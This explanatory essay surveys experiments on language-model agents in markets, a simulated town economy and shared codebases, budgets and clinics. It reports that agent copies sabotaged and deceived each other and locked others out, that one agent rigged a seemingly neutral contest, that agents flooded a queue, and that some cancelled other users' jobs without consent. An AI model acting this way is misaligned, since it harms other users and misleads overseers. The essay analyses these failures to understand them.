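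Prior knowledge of the experiment may also have helped some of the stronger models. When asked, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could identify the experiment from its instructions, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes used the price equation, which nobody had given it. None of them guessed how high prices had risen in the bubbles with human participants, so they were probably not copying the published results.

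### Why traders looked more rational in 2025

An earlier experiment had suggested that language models would keep markets calm. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had 20 copies of a model trade shares with each other for 30 rounds. Cash earned 5% interest a round, each share paid an average dividend of 0.70 a round, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end, so a share was always worth 14.

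When Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o agents were the traders, the price was typically within 1 of the share's fundamental value of 14 (root-mean-square deviation). With GPT-3.5 it was typically off by 5, and the average price in 19 human markets was off by about 21. Gemini 1.5 Pro underpriced the share instead, trading well below 14 for a time, even though anyone who bought and held at that price could expect to gain. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models shouldn't replace human participants in such experiments.

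The rules probably explain part of the contrast with *Machine Spirits*. A trader who correctly thinks the price is too high can profit by selling. The cash from selling a share at 28 earns 1.40 of interest a round, twice the average dividend, and the trader avoids a loss when the experimenters buy the shares back. A forecaster can't sell. If five agents forecast 600 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 489, and the sixth earns nothing for having valued the share correctly.

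But the rules can't be the whole explanation, because people formed bubbles under both sets. Results also vary between experiments with nearly identical rules. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran almost the same market for 20 rounds. Prices were typically off by 4.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.3 with GPT-4o, several times the error in the earlier study, even though the prompt stated outright that the share was always worth 14. The prompts also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested which difference mattered. For example, Henning and colleagues had warned agents that if they paid more than 14 near the end, they might be left with shares worth only 14.

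The choice of model matters at least as much. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, Llama 3.1 70B was typically off by nearly 11, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, was typically off by about 0.2. Across all 14 models, agents forecast further price increases when they had just seen the price go up, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do.

Prompts can also change the result. The average price was about 17 with the standard prompt, 22 with one that encouraged agents to ride a bubble and resell, and 15.4 with one that discouraged this. Memory is a less likely explanation for the bubbles in *Machine Spirits*. Saxena and colleagues varied how many earlier answers each agent could see of its own, and the three models they checked behaved much as before.

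### When different forecasts steady a market

Muth expected individual mistakes to cancel out if they were not strongly correlated. Copies of one model don't reliably meet this condition. In four of the five models that formed bubbles, the error that all six copies shared was larger than the differences between them.

Mixing models should help if some of them don't follow the trend. Suppose four of six agents expect the price's distance from 60 to be 1.5 times the last distance they saw, and the other two always forecast 60. The average forecast is then as far from 60 as the last price they saw. The distance shrinks by 5% a period, so the two agents that always forecast 60 are enough to stop the bubble. If those two also follow the trend, the distance grows by 43% a period.

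Saxena and colleagues ran a market with one agent from each of six models. On their own, only two of the models had formed bubbles, and two others had kept their forecasts at or very near 60. Yet 26 of the 50 mixed-market runs produced a bubble, and in six of those the large swings came only in the second half. The price rose well above 660, which is about the highest it could have reached if the two steady agents had kept forecasting 60.

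To see how the steady models adapted, the researchers put each one in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both began by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched slowly and for a while averaged the trend with the value of 60. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict the other agents' forecasts and base its own on them.

| Sixth agent | Periods for a bubble to reach its peak | Periods for the price to halve | Sixth agent's average earnings |
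|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 |

GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubbles and earned less than the other agents, while Gemini-3-Flash made the bubbles sharper and earned more. Both fell well short of the 1,300 points an agent with perfect foresight would have earned, so models that had looked rational among copies of themselves no longer looked rational when mixed with different agents.

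Rewarding accuracy therefore gives a steadying agent a reason to stop steadying the others. Gemini-3-Flash adapted too quickly to act as the slow-learning optimists did when they saved the joint project in the earlier example.

In trading markets, an agent that thinks the price is too high can sell, and this reduced mispricing in some markets. Ouyang and Sui found that mispricing with GPT-4o Mini was much lower when half the traders were DeepSeek V3, which had priced the share almost perfectly on its own. Other mixed markets were mispriced as badly as markets with only the worse of their two models. Henning and colleagues ran three markets that mixed six models, and one produced a clear bubble. Agents in these markets can't sell shares they don't own, so sceptics can no longer hold the price down once they have sold all their shares.

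### A town where the money stopped moving

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, gave agents a whole local economy. They simulated the lakeside district of Pokhara, in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 agents who could work, shop and talk to each other. Some of the agents owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks. The researchers compared runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many:

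| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.51 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Agents also spent little of the money they received directly. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 agents chosen at random, and 13 simulated days later they still held about 97% of it. By two estimates they had spent 3% to 4%, compared with the 20% to 50% that studies of human households typically find.

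This looks like Diamond's island, where nobody climbs for coconuts because nobody else does, but it is a coordination failure only if agents held back because they expected others to. An owner with three times as many sales could try a higher price without waiting for anyone. Some owners might fear losing customers to cheaper neighbours, but they should at least have considered a change. In a typical run, agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in some 28,000 actions.

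The town also seems to lack the strategic complementarity required for a second equilibrium. Wages didn't rise even when sales rose sharply, so one agent's spending didn't give the others more income to spend.

Inertia is the better explanation, and part of it came from the design. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that prices were sticky by construction. With 762 businesses and only 100 agents, many businesses probably had no agent in charge. But the agents were also slow to react when they had good reason to. At least 94% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations. The agents kept sending invitations even though an error message explained the limit. In one run, that message appeared 3,894 times.

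Replacing the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every measured outcome and lowered median wealth by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but six matched pairs of runs may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, but they haven't tried it. If a reminder alone led owners to raise wages, inertia would explain why they hadn't done so before. If owners raised wages only after hearing that other owners were doing so, their expectations of one another would matter after all. Such a test should run for longer than two weeks, because the ranking of agents by wealth barely changed in that time. The correlation between the starting and final rankings was 0.96 over two weeks, 0.83 over 12 weeks, and 0.75 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks.

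## 2026: Agents sharing code, budgets and computing capacity

Agents that share a code repository or a computing budget depend on each other more than the business owners in the simulated town did, because anything one agent changes or uses up affects the others. In 2026, several research groups gave language-model agents work that involved this kind of sharing.

### Shared goals and conflicting ones

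A year earlier, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had sorted the ways groups of agents fail by what the agents want. They call it *conflict* when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. *Miscoordination* is when agents with the same goal fall short of the best result. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because it includes two learners stuck on a payoff of 7 in the climbing game, even though their actions form an equilibrium.

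In one of their own experiments, two GPT-3.5 models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other had learned to pull over to the left, as in India. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. If agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none of them gains by lying. The researchers were less hopeful about conflict, which greater ability might make worse. Most of the 2026 experiments gave agents different instructions or different people to serve, so they mainly test the prediction about conflict.

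### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, in a new programming language. Each copy was told to use a different language, and at first none knew the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

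Copies of every model soon decided that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own, and the sabotage grew more aggressive and deceptive. The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst. Most of their conflicts either ended when one copy locked the others out or were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled most of theirs within two hours. In 98% of Mythos 5 runs, all three copies ended the conflict by accepting a truce.

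The truces came about when copies realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not out to harm them. Sabotage might stop an attacker, but it can't resolve a contradiction in the instructions, and it gives the other copies a reason to retaliate. Many of the copies that understood this apologised in notes, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

Some agents made peace without waiting for a human to intervene. In several runs, the Mythos 5 copies held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program, and the losers gave up their original instructions. The copy working in Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The Mythos models also often locked the others out before making peace, so the most capable models were not the least aggressive at the start.

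### How much of the fight was self-fulfilling?

Part of the conflict was unavoidable, because the program could end up in only one language. At least two of the three copies were going to fail at their task, whatever they expected of each other.

The belief in saboteurs, by contrast, resembled the rumour about Merton's bank. It was false at first and came true because the copies acted on it. Once they began to retaliate, a copy that suspected deliberate damage was right. The intention-reading agents in the noisy prisoner's dilemma fell into a similar spiral, started by accidental defections rather than contradictory instructions.

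Whether better expectations could have prevented the fight depends on what the copies wanted. Suppose a copy cares only about getting its own language adopted. If the others stand back, it can take over the program unopposed, and if they fight, it has to fight too. Trying to take over is better in both cases, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the others wouldn't change that. Now suppose the copy wants a working program, as its user probably does. Fighting then makes sense only if the others fight, so a truce can be an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

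The Mythos models seem closer to the second case. In some runs, a copy that had already won by force undid its win and agreed to a truce. A copy that cared only about its own language would have had no reason to do this. Self-fulfilling pessimism therefore explains the sabotage fairly well, at least in these models, but it doesn't explain the dispute that led to it.

### A flooded queue

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system that could accept only a limited number, and they had no way to communicate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. This looks like a panic, but it may not have depended on expectations at all.

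Suppose ten agents receive places in proportion to how often they ask. If each asks once a second, each gets 10% of the places. An agent that asks 30 times a second while the rest ask once gets 77% (30/39). If the other nine all ask 30 times a second, an agent that still asks once gets less than 0.4% (1/271). Asking more often gets an agent a larger share in both cases, so it has reason to flood the system even if it expects the others to hold back. On these assumptions, limiting how often each agent may ask would help, but reassuring agents about the others would not.

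Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that this depends on the model and its instructions. It also stresses how alike the agents are. When 30 agents started work on a project at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. If one agent thinks of flooding a queue, the rest probably will too.

### Avoiding conflict by working apart

Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository, and they submitted changes to be merged into the common version.

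In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because the typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared a lot of code and still merged most of their changes.

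Editing only your own files is a little like hunting hare in a stag hunt, because it works whatever the others do. An agent that edits a shared file may lose its work if the others aren't careful, so a group could get stuck working apart even if its members would do better together. Sonnet 5's results show that sharing was possible, but all the groups produced bad games, so the results don't show that sharing was better. The researchers also didn't report what the agents expected to happen if they shared, so caution is only one possible reason for working apart.

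Agents lose little by working separately on some tasks, such as searches in which one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Given the same amount of computing, Mythos Preview agents searching for software flaws as a coordinated group found about as many as agents working separately, once the researchers counted only flaws in the parts of the code that both sets of agents had been told to search.

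### When a shared forecast can't be right

Similarity does more harm when agents need to do different things. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described the standard example, a bar called El Farol that is worth visiting only if it isn't too crowded. If everyone expects it to be quiet, everyone goes and it is packed, but if everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes. Any definite forecast they all share becomes false once they act on it, as in the cobweb market, whereas in a stag hunt it would become true.

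*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) describes a test in which three or four language-model agents share a limited resource, such as electricity or computing power. In each round, an agent either requests one unit or holds back. It gains a point if it requests when there is enough for everyone who asked, or holds back when there isn't. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents can see how many of them made requests in the last five to ten rounds, but they can't communicate.

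With four agents and two units, the results were:

| Agents | Rounds with too many requests |
|---|---|
| Each flips a coin (calculated) | 31.25% |
| Smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku | 53.8% |
| Larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% |

Mori and Johnson think the models did worse than coin flips because they reason alike. Several agents see that demand was low in the last two rounds, conclude that it will be low again, and all make a request. Coin flips don't depend on past demand, so a pattern in it can't push them all toward the same choice.

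The larger models were asking too often as well as at the same time. There were too many requests, meaning at least three for the two units, in 72.5% of rounds, so these models must have averaged at least 2.2 requests a round. The scoring encouraged this. If the other three agents each make a request at random half the time, the fourth gains a point half the time by making a request but only one time in eight by holding back. If all four agents respond to this incentive, they reach an equilibrium in which each makes a request about 65% of the time and there are too many requests in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as self-interested players would at this equilibrium, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

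The gap between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson point out that the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities they gave the agents in their prompts. These personalities made a big difference when three agents competed for one unit:

| What the prompt told all three agents | Rounds with too many requests |
|---|---|
| Expect the bar not to be too crowded | 89% |
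| Expect recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Do the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Be cautious and avoid crowds | 25% |

If each agent made a request at random a third of the time, the group would exceed the limit in 25.9% of rounds, so only the cautious group did as well as chance. Optimism was the most harmful attitude here, although it helps a group of stag hunters. Contrarians also did badly, because agents that all try to do the opposite of what the others do end up making the same choice.

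About a quarter of the agents in the study were so cautious that they rarely made requests, and their longest wait for the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. Mori and Johnson recommend letting a language model set the probability of making a request, then using a random draw to decide whether to make it. This breaks up the synchronised demand without requiring the agents to predict one another.

### One agent for each person, or one for everyone

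People increasingly have agents of their own, and those agents have to share things with other people's. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether this arrangement costs anything compared with having one agent look after everybody. They built 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
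- Programmers try to get their changes into a software release before a deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a clinic that is already full.
- A group orders food or makes a booking together, and one member has a special request.

In every setting, the group did worse with separate agents, even when they could send each other messages. The table gives the average results for two Claude models:

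| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

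In the group orders, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as a team did. Without messages, teams rarely honoured it, and they achieved only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the best possible result with the computing budget.

### Why nobody cut their own jobs

One of the budget scenarios shows how low expectations could produce such a result. Four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total (tokens are the pieces of text by which companies meter model use), but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out after about five hours, before any job finishes.

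Two of the researchers, Rosa and Omar, have told their agents that their jobs can wait. Rosa's jobs need 90 million tokens and Omar's need 72 million. If only Rosa's agent cancels its jobs, the budget runs out after seven and a half hours, before any job finishes. If Omar's agent cancels too, the budget lasts about 12 hours, which is still too short. The other two agents have to cut another 26 million tokens between them for all the remaining jobs to finish.

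At the planned speeds, one agent's sacrifice achieves nothing unless others make one too. Because of this strategic complementarity, an agent that expects the others to do nothing has little reason to sacrifice first.

The results fit this account but don't establish it. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. The researchers didn't ask the agents what they expected of each other, and an agent that thinks it should watch over only its own user's jobs would behave the same way.

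Some agents solved the problem by stopping or shrinking others' jobs without consent, since the rules let any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A group can thus get more done because one agent ignores the others' wishes, but few users would accept that as a remedy.

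### Leaders and stated priorities

Adding a leader was a better remedy for the budget problem. Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own to decide how the team should spend its tokens. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless teams at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible result.

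When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent. This comparison favors the teams, because all the leaders were told to spend tokens where they would do the most good, while the single agent was only told to do its best for everyone. In teams of sixteen, the leader helped, but the teams still did worse than the single agent.

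The software release suggests that the priorities mattered more than the leader. Left to themselves, teams merged changes in an order that had little to do with their value. With a leader, a ranked list of priorities and an early decision to drop the least important change, both Claude models reached 97% of the best possible result. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the list alone. Sonnet 5 agents did too, once they had also been told to drop the last item. A public ranking settles who should give way, so the agents no longer have to guess. (Each of these versions ran only a few times per scenario.)

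Appointing a leader doesn't always help. In the fantasy-game experiment, naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference. A leader can break a deadlock, but a group that follows it too readily also adopts its mistakes. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that groups with conflicting requirements could remain deadlocked if the agent in the middle summarised their views without making a decision. But when the researchers presented one agent as an authority, the others consistently dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of whatever that agent preferred.

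### Habits at the clinic

To get an urgent patient seen on time, the clinic's agents had to move another patient's routine appointment and then find that patient a new one. The teams often avoided this. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list, and Opus 5 agents tended to book the urgent patient for a later day.

Missing information explained only some of the failures. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent came in over several calls. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but nobody made the booking in time. The figure for Sonnet 5 teams was 47%, so missing facts mattered more for them. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 69.5% of cases when agents could message each other and 81.0% when they couldn't, though agents could read shared patient notes in both setups.

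Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on what it learned from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's rate without these instructions. Since rules about what to do prevented so many failures, the agents' own habits probably caused more of them than their expectations of each other did.

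### Reading messages before acting

In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had seen the request before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Messages arrived between turns, so an agent could place the order mid-turn while the request was still waiting. The order matched the request in 19% to 36% of cases when the agent hadn't seen it, compared with 56% to 68% when it had.

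Paliskara and colleagues took runs in which Claude teams had failed and ran them again with various changes. Some would have succeeded the second time by luck, so the first row of the table is the baseline:

| Change | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read all its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
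| The same, plus notes on each item and confirmation from its owner | 78.9% | 72.0% |

A leader made no difference here, presumably because it could order too early as easily as any other agent. Forcing the agent to read its messages worked much better. When a single word was enough to get language models to hunt stag, every agent had received the others' words before it chose. In ordinary software, someone has to build in that sequence.

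### Training agents together

These remedies all change the agents' instructions or surroundings, but developers can also train agents to work together. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach goals as a group. Its researcher Noam Brown explained this approach in interviews quoted in *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, from the newsletter Understanding AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved a famous mathematical problem together in a few days.

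This success fits Hammond and colleagues' expectation that coordination would get easier for agents with a common goal. It is weaker evidence about agents that work for different people. Understanding AI raises the possibility that outside agents on the open internet could persuade an agent trained to be collaborative to work against its own user.
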